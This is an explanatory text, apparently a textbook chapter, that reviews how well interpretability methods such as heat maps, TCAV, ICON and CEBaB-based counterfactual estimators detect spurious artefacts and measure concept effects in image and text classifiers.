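The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from cars using training data in which every car, but no cat, has a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. It scores 98.0% on a marked test set but only 63.0% on a clean one. This drop of 35 points shows that the classifier relies on the square. An ordinary classifier, trained without the squares, scores 83.5% on the marked set and 86.5% on the clean one, so its accuracy also changes, but by only three points.

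A gap in accuracy depends on how many test images carry the artefact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a more direct measure. They took images that the model did not assign to the artefact's class $j$, added the artefact, and counted how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with artefact}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big).$$

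Each image and its altered copy form a counterfactual pair, so the score measures the model's use of the artefact and not just an association with it. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on the artefact if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

### Looking for an unknown artefact

Adebayo and colleagues planted three artefacts in images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands, from which a model estimates the stage of bone development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They then tested three types of explanation. Attribution methods produced heat maps of the input, TCAV scored concepts chosen by the researchers, and influence functions ranked the training images by how much each had affected the model's error on a given test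 image.

They compared heat maps using structural similarity, a standard measure on which two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For a tagged image, the ideal heat map of a model that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. A heat map from a normal model should look nothing like this, but the scores were close:

| Attribution method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: normal model | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: normal model |
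|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more cleanly in models that ignored it than in models that relied on it. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with other attribution methods in their watermark experiment. For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35, even in models that relied on it.

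TCAV did better, detecting the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them and raising no false alarms on normal models, though it was less reliable at detecting the blur. When a model relied on the tag, influence functions returned more tagged training images for a tagged test image. However, a common quality check for this method is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class. That share also rose in the defective models, which could give a user false confidence in them.

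All of this requires a user who already suspects the tag. To simulate a user who doesn't, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations for defective and normal models, using untagged images. TCAV scores for the concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist or the finger joints, did not differ detectably between the two. They concluded that the heat maps would not alert the user either.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without an explanation, the median rating for defective models was 4. With any of the three types of explanation, it was 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. Telling participants about possible artefacts made a difference only with TCAV, where the median fell to 2.

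### Information that people miss

The evidence about heat maps is weaker than that from the user study. On untagged images, the similarity between heat maps from defective and normal models was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods, which Adebayo and colleagues would call weak. The heat maps differed, but we can't tell whether the artefact was the reason without knowing how much they differ between two normal models.

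Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, addressed this by replacing the user with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. A second network received explanations from 70 models of each type and learned to tell which type had produced them. The Explainer Divergence Score is this network's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Chance level is 0.5 for every type of explanation, so heat maps and concept scores can be compared. The older measures have no such baseline. In a test with artificial heat maps, an older measure of how well explanations reveal a known artefact gave 0.965 for pure noise and 1.000 for perfect heat maps, while the new score gave 0.51 and 0.82.

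Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artefact. All three types of explanation scored above chance. On the three-dimensional shapes, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.987 and 1.00. It scored at least 0.98 even on images that had no artefact and came from classes that never had one in training, where a person would see nothing unusual. On the flat shapes, it scored between 0.72 and 0.83. Concept extraction, which identifies concepts from the model's activations, was usually the weakest, with scores from 0.57 to 0.74.

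The heat maps therefore contained information about the defect that people would miss. But the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with exactly that defect, which an auditor who receives a single model would not have. The classifier also detects only that a model belongs to the defective group, without identifying the artefact, and it could do so from any side effect of training on altered data. Cardozo and colleagues' result contradicts the view that explanations of clean images are uninformative, but not the finding that users fail to discover an artefact they don't expect.

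### Two ways to compute a concept's direction

TCAV did best in the user study, but its scores depend on how researchers compute the concept activation vector. They usually use the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the concept. As in the suppressor example, these weights also cancel noise. If a concept $t$ and a disturbance $d$ give two units the activations $a_1 = t + d$ and $a_2 = d$, the weights point along $(1, -1)$, which cancels $d$. If the model's output increases with $a_2$ and doesn't depend on $a_1$, adding the concept to an image has no effect on the output. But a step along $(1, -1)$ lowers $a_2$, and with it the output, for every image, so TCAV would wrongly give the concept a strong negative score.

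*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed instead using the covariance between each unit's activation and the concept's label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this gives the difference between the average activations with and without it. In the example, the direction is $(1, 0)$, and a step along it correctly leaves the output unchanged.

To test this on real networks, the researchers added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one class. A third dataset contained artificial birds, with each of the ten species defined by a single body part. For each image with the concept, they made a copy without it and took the difference in activations as the true direction. The difference in averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, on all three datasets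 and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard image network. The weights were better for identifying which images contained the concept, which is what the classifier had learned to do.

On the birds, the defining part is the only valid basis for the decision, so TCAV should give it the most extreme score possible. TCAV did so in all three networks tested when the directions came from the difference in averages, but in only one when they came from classifier weights. Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to train a model not to rely on an artefact. In VGG-16, directions from the difference in averages reduced the share of attribution on the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while directions from classifier weights left it at 54% or more. In the other two networks, neither type of direction changed that share much.

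A difference in averages removes variation unrelated to the concept, but not the influence of other concepts that occur with it. If most images with a timestamp also show a microscope lens, the difference will reflect both. The TCAV score also measures only how often the output would rise, not by how much. In a layer followed only by a linear step, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score for a given output is always 0 or 1, however small the effect.

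### ICON: dividing up a layer's variance

Probes and CAVs examine one concept at a time. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why these methods flag concepts that are merely correlated with something the model uses. ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) scores all concepts together by how much of the variance in a layer's activations each one explains. Three of these researchers also worked on the improved CAVs.

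The user supplies a set of images labelled with every candidate concept and with the outcome that the model predicts. The outcome stands in for whatever genuine evidence the model has found that is not on the list. After putting all variables on the same scale, the method works as follows:

1. Partial least squares, a standard statistical technique, finds one weighted combination of the concepts and one weighted combination of the layer's units that have the largest possible covariance with each other.
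2. The method subtracts what this pair accounts for and looks for the next pair in the remainder. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between concepts and units.
3. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by their squared weight and adds them one by one to a regression that predicts the combination of units. Each concept receives only the variance that the higher-ranked ones have not already explained.
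4. It adds up each concept's share over all pairs.

If $\gamma_i$ lists how strongly each unit follows the $i$-th combination of units, and $\Delta SS_{i,k}$ is the variance that concept $c_k$ adds in step 3, then the importance of the concept in layer $H$ is

$$\text{Imp}(c_k) = \sum_i \frac{\|\gamma_i\|^2\, \Delta SS_{i,k}}{\text{Var}(H)}.$$

All the shares, together with an unexplained remainder, sum to 1. This makes them comparable between layers.

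Step 3 contains the decision that matters most. Variance that two correlated concepts could both explain has no uniquely correct owner, and ICON gives all of it to the concept with the larger weight. The loan model shows the consequences. Income and postcode have a correlation of 0.8, and model A uses only income. In model B, one standard deviation of income changes the score twice as much as one standard deviation of postcode. The table applies ICON and three older measures to the score itself, leaving out the outcome for simplicity:

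| Share of variance credited | A: income | A: postcode | B: income | B: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the concept explains alone (marginal $R^2$) | 100% | 64% | 96% | 82% |
| What is lost without it (partial $R^2$) | 36% | 0% | 18% | 4% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley $R^2$) | 68% | 32% | 57% | 43% |
| ICON | 100% | 0% | 96% | 4% |

ICON gives exactly the right answer for model A. For model B, it almost misses a concept that has half the effect of income. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false positives and acknowledge that it is a convention.

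### The ToyBrains simulation

To measure errors, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a program that draws 64-by-64-pixel pictures from 16 attributes, such as the position and colour of shapes. It also generates a yes-or-no outcome and 100 concepts:

| Role of the concept | Number | True importance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Affects both the picture and the outcome | 2 | Measured |
| Affects only the picture | 13 | Measured |
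| Affects only the outcome | 3 | 0 |
| Correlated with one of the 15 concepts above that affect the picture | 60 | 0 |
| Unrelated to everything | 22 | 0 |

A network receives only the picture, so the last 85 concepts cannot influence it. One other attribute, which represents a real sign of disease, affects both the picture and the outcome but has no corresponding concept.

Rane and colleagues varied how strongly this attribute and the two shared concepts affected the outcome, which gave six scenarios. For each they trained networks of five different widths from three random starting points, 90 networks in all. The true importance of a concept $z$ in a layer $H$ is the share of variance that comes from setting it to its different values:

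$$\text{Imp}_{\text{true}}(z) = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid do(z)]\big)}{\text{Var}(H)}.$$

Each method received 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts. Rane and colleagues rescaled each method's scores to sum to 1 and computed their total variation distance from the truth, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. This distance equals the share of importance that the method misallocates.

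They tested seven other methods: linear probes, both types of CAV, the three older measures in the table above, and regression coefficients. In the layer two steps before the output, ICON's error was 0.34, against 0.52 for the best alternative, marginal $R^2$. One step before the output, it was 0.22, against 0.39 for partial $R^2$. At the output, partial $R^2$ was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. Probe and CAV scores are not shares of variance, so part of their error reflects the difference in scale, but this does not affect the comparisons with marginal and partial $R^2$.

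Most of ICON's advantage came from how it scored irrelevant concepts. When their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance probes assigned them grew eight- to twelvefold, while the importance ICON assigned them grew by at most a fifth. ICON also needed less data, as its error levelled off at about 250 pictures, while partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 to reach the same error one step before the output. This matters in medicine, where researchers often have only a few hundred fully labelled cases. With plenty of labelled data, partial $R^2$ may be enough.

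### Microscopes and timestamps

The second test used 24,536 photographs of skin conditions. Rane and colleagues pasted the round edge of a microscope lens onto a chosen share of the melanoma images, from 0% to 90%, and trained a VGG-16 network on each version. They measured each network's reliance on this artefact as the difference in balanced accuracy between a test set with the artefact in the same share of melanomas and a clean test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the nine diagnostic classes. The difference rose steadily from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with the artefact in 10% of melanoma images to 7.0 points for the one trained with it in 90%.

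Those figures are averages over nine classes, but only the melanoma images differ between the two test sets, so the effect looks about nine times smaller than it is for melanomas. A difference of 7.0 points means that the share of melanomas the network recognises falls by around 60 percentage points when the lens is missing. The number of marked test images also grows along the series, which exaggerates the trend. Among marked melanomas, the lens adds roughly 18 points of accuracy in the 10% network and 70 in the 90% network, a fourfold increase, while the raw figures increase 35-fold.

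Rane and colleagues applied ICON to all ten networks using the same test images, with nine artefacts and nine diagnoses as candidates. The share it gave to the lens at the output followed the trend, rising from almost nothing to 43% of the variance that the candidates explained. The lens appeared in the early layers of both the clean network and the one trained with 40%, because it was visible in the pictures, but it faded before the output only in the clean network. Probes and CAVs showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

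Rane and colleagues then tested the clean network, which had never seen the lens artefact in training, on sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total in the last two layers for every set. The linear probe gave it more as the correlation rose, up to 12%, because a probe can predict the presence of a lens from the activations of a network that recognises melanoma. Both types of CAV gave it high scores that varied with no clear pattern.

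Timestamps produced a similar result. The network trained with 40% relied on the lens, but its training images contained no timestamps. As the correlation between timestamp and lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95, ICON's score for the timestamp stayed below 1%, while the probe's rose. CAVs from classifier weights gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11%. CAVs from differences in averages gave it about 9% throughout, more than an equal share among 18 candidates. The improved CAVs therefore point in a better direction but still fail to separate two artefacts that occur together.

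The correct answer in these false-positive tests is an assumption. Rane and colleagues set the importance of an unseen artefact to zero because the network cannot have learned to rely on it. But networks can react to unfamiliar objects, as the textbook's ordinary classifier did to the white square. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score would have shown whether the network reacted to the artefact, since it only requires adding a lens or timestamp and checking the output again.

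### How far the reference favours ICON

In ToyBrains, a concept's true importance is its share of variance, the quantity that ICON estimates. This does not measure the concept's share in the decision, since features that a network uses equally can differ greatly in variance. The 13 concepts that affected only the picture accounted for between 72% and 84% of the true importance in the layer two steps before the output, but 1% or 2% at the output. A method that made no errors in that earlier layer would therefore mostly list concepts that barely influence the decision.

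Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through the layers to see which ones last until the output. The result then depends on the output layer, where ICON had no advantage over partial $R^2$, which needs only the network's outputs and the concept labels. The skin-cancer test did not include partial $R^2$, so it doesn't show whether this simpler method would also have dismissed the unseen artefacts.

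Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) face a similar objection in *Hide and Seek*. Their method finds the part of an image that shows a concept, covers it, and measures the change in the output. They test it against reference scores produced in much the same way, but using separately marked regions. On celebrity portraits, the method's scores for one network had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the reference, against 0.32 for TCAV. They acknowledge that the similarity might inflate the result and ran a further experiment to address it. Their reference at least measures a change in the output, but a black patch over a mouth hides more than a smile and is unlike anything in the training data.

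ICON's low rate of false positives does not depend on the choice of reference, because the 85 irrelevant ToyBrains concepts had no influence on the networks by any definition. ICON attributed less influence to them than the other methods did. The simulation is a weaker test of false negatives, because all the factors that affected the pictures were independent of each other. Whenever two concepts shared variance, at most one of them had its own effect, so attributing all the influence to the stronger concept worked well. The simulation included no network like loan model B, which uses two correlated factors.

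### The list of candidates

ICON also needs the list of concepts in advance, so it does not solve the problem that Adebayo and colleagues raised. If an auditor of loan model A left income off the list, ICON would attribute 64% of the variance to postcode and leave 36% unexplained. Rane and colleagues present a large unexplained share as a warning that something may be missing from the list. But in the skin-cancer networks, this share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. At the output, it was about 55% in the clean network and 42% in the one that relied on the lens, so an auditor who took the larger share as a sign of a hidden shortcut would have suspected the clean network. The unexplained share also includes listed concepts that the network stores nonlinearly.

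Pasting an artefact into a picture and checking the output is a simpler test than any of these methods, when the artefact can be pasted in. ICON is more useful for concepts that nobody can edit, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. Rane and colleagues applied it to two networks trained on brain scans from the UK Biobank, with 30 candidate concepts and no planted artefact. One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which drinking and sex were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This shows that the scans contained little other evidence of drinking that such a network could learn. It is only indirect evidence about the original network, which the researchers could have tested on men and women separately.

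The other network estimated people's age. Apart from age itself, the probe's top candidates were employment status and sex, while ICON gave every concept other than age less than half a percent. Rane and colleagues tested eight concepts statistically to see whether the estimate still depended on each one after accounting for age and the other seven. The test detected dependence on only three, which were the three ICON had ranked highest. It detected no dependence on the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly. This agreement is encouraging, but ICON and the test both measure what a concept adds beyond the others on the list, so a factor missing from the list could distort the results of both.

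## Restaurant reviews rewritten by people: CEBaB

*CEBaB* uses restaurant reviews that people were paid to rewrite by hand, because in 2022 no program could reliably turn a review that praises the food into one that criticises it. Each original and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair, which researchers can use to check an extraction method's estimate of a concept effect.

### Writing the pairs

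The team started with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to edit a review to meet a goal, such as making its verdict on the food negative, while leaving everything else unchanged. The goals concerned four aspects: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each aspect can be positive, negative or, if the review gives no opinion on it, unknown. One of the paper's toy examples starts from the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." An editor can make the food negative by changing the lobster from excellent to terrible, or make it unknown by leaving the lobster out.

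With these edits, the collection grew to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the editor's goal. At least three of the five workers agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts. Two texts form a pair if they come from the same original and differ in the label of only one aspect, so two edits of the same review can also form a pair.

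The team put all versions of a review in the same part of the data, so that no model would be tested on a rewrite of a review it had trained on. They also made a smaller training set with only one version of each review, which cut the number of training texts from 11,728 to 1,755. A model trained on both lobster reviews, one with four stars and one with two, could learn the effect of food directly by comparing them, but real training data rarely contain such pairs. The team therefore trained the classifiers in the main experiments on the smaller set, and the extraction methods tested in 2022 were not trained on the edited versions either.

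### Measuring an effect and an error

Let $f$ be a classifier that outputs five probabilities, one for each star rating. Someone writes the review $x$ after a visit $u$, and the aspect $C$ has the value $c$ in it. The individual causal concept effect of changing this value to $c'$ is

$$\text{ICaCE}(x,c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c'),\,U=u] - f(x).$$

The condition $U=u$ keeps the rest of the visit the same, and the average covers the reviews that the diner might then have written. Nobody can observe those reviews, so *CEBaB* uses the human rewrite $x'$ instead:

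$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}(x,x') = f(x') - f(x).$$

Averaging this over the set $D$ of all pairs with the same change gives an estimate of the concept effect that Goyal and colleagues defined:

$$\widehat{\text{CaCE}}(C,c,c') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\big(f(x')-f(x)\big).$$

An extraction method has to estimate the individual effect without seeing $x'$. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the measured effects. As an invented example, suppose a classifier responds to the lobster review like this:

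| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the original | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Output with terrible lobster | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Measured effect $e$ | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| A method's estimate $m$ | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

*CEBaB* uses three distances:

$$\text{L2} = \|e-m\| = \sqrt{0^2+0.2^2+0.1^2+0.2^2+0.1^2} \approx 0.32,$$

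$$\text{norm difference} = \big|\,\|e\|-\|m\|\,\big| \approx |0.62-0.32| = 0.30,$$

$$\text{cosine distance} = 1-\frac{e\cdot m}{\|e\|\,\|m\|} \approx 1-\frac{0.19}{0.62\times0.32} \approx 0.03.$$

The cosine distance is close to zero because the estimate has almost the right direction. The norm difference is large because the estimate is only half as long as the measured effect. L2 reflects both errors. Cosine distance runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one, and averages about 1 for random guesses. The norm difference ignores direction, so an estimate of $-e$ would get a perfect score of 0. A method whose estimates were always close to zero would have nearly equal L2 and norm-difference errors, both about as large as the average effect.

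### People's ratings and the model's

Using the workers' star ratings instead of the classifier's output gives an edit's effect on human readers. For changes from negative to positive, the table compares this with the effect on BERT, which the team trained to predict star ratings. BERT's output here is the rating it gives the highest probability.

| Aspect | Average change in people's rating | Average change in BERT's rating |
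|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The four aspects rank in the same order for BERT and for people, and *CEBaB* takes the similarity of these figures as a sign that BERT learned the real effects. But service affects BERT's rating 45% more than it affects people's. A method that gave 0.98 as the effect of service would be right about the readers, but *CEBaB* would count this as an error because it scores methods against the model's own outputs. *XAI-TRIS* instead uses an answer key that describes the data.

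The exact size of the gap is less certain. For any single review, the changes from negative to unknown and from unknown to positive must add up to the change from negative to positive. For service, BERT's averages nearly add up (0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34, compared with 1.42), but people's averages do not (0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44, compared with 0.98). Each average comes from a different set of pairs, so part of the gap may depend on which reviews were in each set.

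### Seven ways to estimate an effect

In 2022 the team tested seven methods on four classifiers. All the methods worked with the same four aspects, so none had to discover what mattered.

The simplest was a form of matching that the paper calls approximate counterfactuals. To estimate the effect of changing a review's food label to negative, it predicts the review's four aspect labels with a separate classifier, then changes the food label and picks a random review with the resulting labels. It subtracts the output of the classifier being explained for the original review from its output for the match. For the lobster review, the match would be another review with bad food, good ambiance, poor service and no mention of noise.

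S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and calculates how the prediction changes. CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, takes the average output for all reviews that are negative about food and subtracts the average for all reviews that are positive about food, so it gives the same estimate for every review. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, the estimate for food includes part of the effect of service.

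TCAV and ConceptSHAP both use concept activation vectors. To find each vector, the team trained a linear classifier to separate reviews that give an opinion on an aspect, good or bad, from reviews that don't. TCAV normally reports how often moving along the vector would raise a class's score, but here it reported how steeply each of the five scores would rise or fall. ConceptSHAP starts with no aspects and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. At each stage, a small network approximates the output of the model being explained, using the model's activations along the vectors of the aspects added so far. An aspect's score is the average change in this approximated output when that aspect is added.

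Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the erasure procedure that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, estimates an aspect's effect as the change in output after erasing that aspect. CausaLM retrains the language model so that its activations no longer reveal the aspect but still preserve information about the aspect most correlated with it. It then compares the output of a classifier built on the retrained model with the original classifier's output.

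These are the errors for BERT with five classes, where lower is better:

| Method | Information used for each estimate | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Intended change, predicted labels of all aspects | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Intended change, predicted labels of all aspects | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Intended change | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Model's weights | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
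| CausaLM | Model retrained without the aspect | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Model's weights | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Model's weights | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | None | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

*CEBaB* names matching as the best method overall, although on BERT it was best only on norm difference. S-Learner had the lowest L2 error, and INLP had the lowest cosine distance by a margin smaller than the variation between training runs. Matching was more consistent on the size of effects. Across four classifiers, each tested with two, three and five classes, its norm difference was always the lowest or within 0.01 of the lowest. INLP's good result for direction did not hold on GPT-2, where its cosine distance with five classes was 1.00.

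Matching runs the classifier on two real reviews, so the difference between the outputs tends to have a realistic size, whereas S-Learner and CONEXP smooth out differences between reviews. TCAV estimates the effect from the slope at a single point, and CausaLM compares two separately trained models. The team also suspected that matching and INLP both succeeded because they are closely connected to the original model.

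### How much the labels explain

The methods received different information. Matching and S-Learner received both the intended change and the predicted labels of all four aspects, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM received neither. The intended change alone is useful, since CONEXP, which receives it but not the review, estimated the direction of effects on BERT better than three of the four methods that used the model's internals. The other aspects' labels probably help as well, since S-Learner, which uses them, had lower errors than CONEXP on all three measures.

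This particularly affects TCAV. Its direction runs from reviews that don't mention the food to reviews that do, so it carries little information about whether the food was good or bad. If a method gives the same estimate for an improvement and an equally large deterioration, its cosine distances for the two are $1-\cos\theta$ and $1+\cos\theta$, which average to exactly 1. This may be why TCAV scored 1.00. A fairer test would train the vector on positive against negative reviews and give the method the direction of the aspect's change.

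TCAV's L2 error and norm difference were also almost equal, as they would be if its estimates were close to zero. With only two classes, positive and negative, TCAV's errors on BERT fell to 0.31 and 0.30, about the same as S-Learner's. The paper doesn't explain this improvement. A review often stays positive or negative overall when one aspect changes, so with two classes an estimate near zero will often be about right.

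INLP needed less help because the review usually indicates the direction of the change. Erasing the food from a review that praises it should lower the rating, and erasing it from one that criticises it should raise it. This is the right direction whether the editor removes the opinion or reverses it, but removing it has a smaller effect. Changing food from negative to unknown raised BERT's rating by 1.00 on average, compared with 1.90 for negative to positive. This may explain part of INLP's norm difference of 0.73, which was worse than that of random guesses.

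ConceptSHAP's cosine distance of 1.11 may partly reflect a difference in sign, because ConceptSHAP measures what an aspect contributes to the current output, while many of the edits remove that contribution. Reversing the sign of all its estimates would give a distance of 0.89, which is still poor. The team had also adapted ConceptSHAP, which originally measured contributions to accuracy, to give an estimate for each review. As with TCAV, the scores are evidence against the adapted version, and only indirectly against the method as it is usually used.

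In a later experiment, Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, withheld some of the aspect labels. S-Learner became less accurate when more labels were missing, but it still did better than matching. Its L2 error on BERT rose from 1.10 with one aspect missing to 1.29 with two, while matching scored 1.52 in both cases. S-Learner also had lower errors on the other two measures. Gao and Chen's errors are generally larger than those in *CEBaB*, so they are only comparable with each other.

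### From 2022 to 2026

The original scores soon became outdated. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a copy of the classifier to predict how the original would respond to an edit. In one version, they attached a marker to the review, such as one meaning "food becomes negative", and trained the copy to produce the output that the original gave for the edited review. The other version instead replaced the part of the copy's activations reserved for food with the corresponding activations from a review with bad food. This training forces the copy to store its information about food there, but does not show where the original stores it.

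They trained these copies either on 19,684 pairs with human edits or on 74,574 pairs of separate reviews that matched in every aspect except one. To test whether extra data alone would help, they also gave the human edits to S-Learner, but its L2 error on BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The copies' improvement therefore seems to come from training directly on the classifier's responses to changes.

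In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used language models to write the edits. They told ChatGPT to change one aspect and keep the others the same, then ran the classifier on the edited review. They also trained a smaller model, T5, to write such edits, using *CEBaB*'s human edits as training data. Neither approach needs access to the classifier's internals or a new explainer for each classifier.

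Because writing an edit for every estimate is slow and expensive, they also developed a better form of matching. It uses a text encoder, a network that places similar texts close together, to find the best match. For each training review and intended change, they collected four kinds of text:

- edits by ChatGPT that made the intended change;
- other reviews that had the intended value and matched in the remaining aspects;
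- edits that changed the wrong aspect;
- reviews that differed in the remaining aspects.

The encoder learned to rank them in this order by similarity to the original. It could then pick matches from a collection of real reviews without calling ChatGPT.

The table below compares these methods on BERT with five classes. Gat and colleagues trained their own classifiers, but their result for the original matching method was almost the same as in 2022, so the figures should be roughly comparable.

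| Method | Trained on human edits | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original matching, 2022 | No | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Proxy model with markers, matched reviews | No | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Proxy model with markers, human edits | Yes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Encoder matching, average of ten matches | No | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only, one edit | No | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
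| T5, one edit | Yes | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| T5, average of ten edits | Yes | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The lowest L2 error fell from 0.74 in the 2022 benchmark to 0.36 in Gat and colleagues' 2023 paper. ChatGPT came close to the proxy model without any example edits. Averaging over several reviews also helped nearly every method. Across five classifiers and all three measures, ten reviews chosen at random from those with the intended value gave an average error of 0.54, while a single match by the 2022 method gave 0.58. Much of the 2022 method's error therefore came from relying on one review. With ten matches each, the encoder was only slightly better than the 2022 method, with an average error of 0.46 against 0.49.

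Gat and colleagues also added the human rewrites used for scoring to the collection that the encoder searched, and the encoder's average error with a single match fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The encoder can therefore recognise the right rewrite when it is available, but in practice the collection would not contain it.

Gao and Chen tried to do without edited pairs. They fitted a linear model to the labelled aspects and the part of the model's activations that the labels could not account for. With two aspects unlabelled, their method's cosine distance on BERT was 0.56, against 0.60 for the proxy model and 0.64 for S-Learner. On Llama 3, the most recent model they tested, the figures were 0.50, 0.55 and 0.55. The proxy model was better by 0.01 on L2 in both cases, but it needed human edits for training.

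More recent papers use the measure and the data for other purposes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies concept effects to the explanations language models give for their own answers. Under its definition, an explanation is faithful if the concepts it mentions are the ones that affected the answer. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses *CEBaB* only as a collection of texts with labelled concepts.

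### Is an edit an intervention?

The formula for the individual effect uses the review a diner would have written if the food had been bad and the rest of the visit had been the same. An editor can only approximate that review, usually by changing the words about the food and leaving the rest. After a bad meal, the diner might have written more angrily, or complained about the waiter and forgotten the decor.

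Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LIBERTy* that *CEBaB* tests how well a method imitates human editing. They think language models do well because, like human editors, they change as little as possible, which produces much the same text when reviews are short and simple. On texts generated from a known causal model, they found the opposite ranking, with matching ahead of edits by a language model.

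The results on *CEBaB* fit this criticism but don't prove it. Training on human edits lowered the proxy model's L2 error from 0.63 to 0.45, and the best method was a model trained to write such edits. Both models may have learned the editors' habits, but human edits may also be better counterfactuals than separate reviews with the right labels. ChatGPT's result without example edits shows that a method doesn't need to have seen these editors' work to do well, though ChatGPT could still be editing in the same way.

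How much this matters depends on the question. The difference $f(x')-f(x)$ measures exactly how the classifier's output differs between two texts. That is enough to show how it reacts to what a review says about the food, and a minimal edit helps because less else changes. Predicting how a worse kitchen would affect the restaurant's predicted ratings requires the review that a disappointed diner would have written. The benchmark also assumes that the four aspects don't influence each other. But a loud room can spoil the ambiance, and an edit that changes only the noise misses this effect.

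Some edits are questionable even as a measurement of the response to wording. In a random sample published with *CEBaB*, one pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the same sentence with "loved" instead of "hated". The first is labeled negative about the ambiance, and the second is labeled as giving no opinion on it. The human rating goes from one star to five, and the whole difference is attributed in the benchmark to removing a complaint about the ambiance. Three of the five workers chose each label, enough for a majority.

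The edits also vary between editors. In 176 cases, the collection contains two edits of the same review with the same goal. Their final ratings usually differed by no more than one star. The team considered this a minor problem, but one star is about as much as people's average rating changed when the service went from negative to positive. Even a perfect method would have some error, because it could not predict which wording an editor would choose. Running the classifiers on both versions would give a rough estimate of the lowest possible error.

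Gat and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for using counterfactuals. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when its true effect is larger. They proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful if the classifier's average output on those counterfactuals equals its average output under a real intervention. For methods that use only observed data, they showed that one can construct a case where the methods fail, by adding a hidden common cause that reverses the order of two effects but leaves the observed texts unchanged. *CEBaB* cannot test whether a language model's edits meet the requirement for approximate counterfactuals, because its reference also consists of edits.

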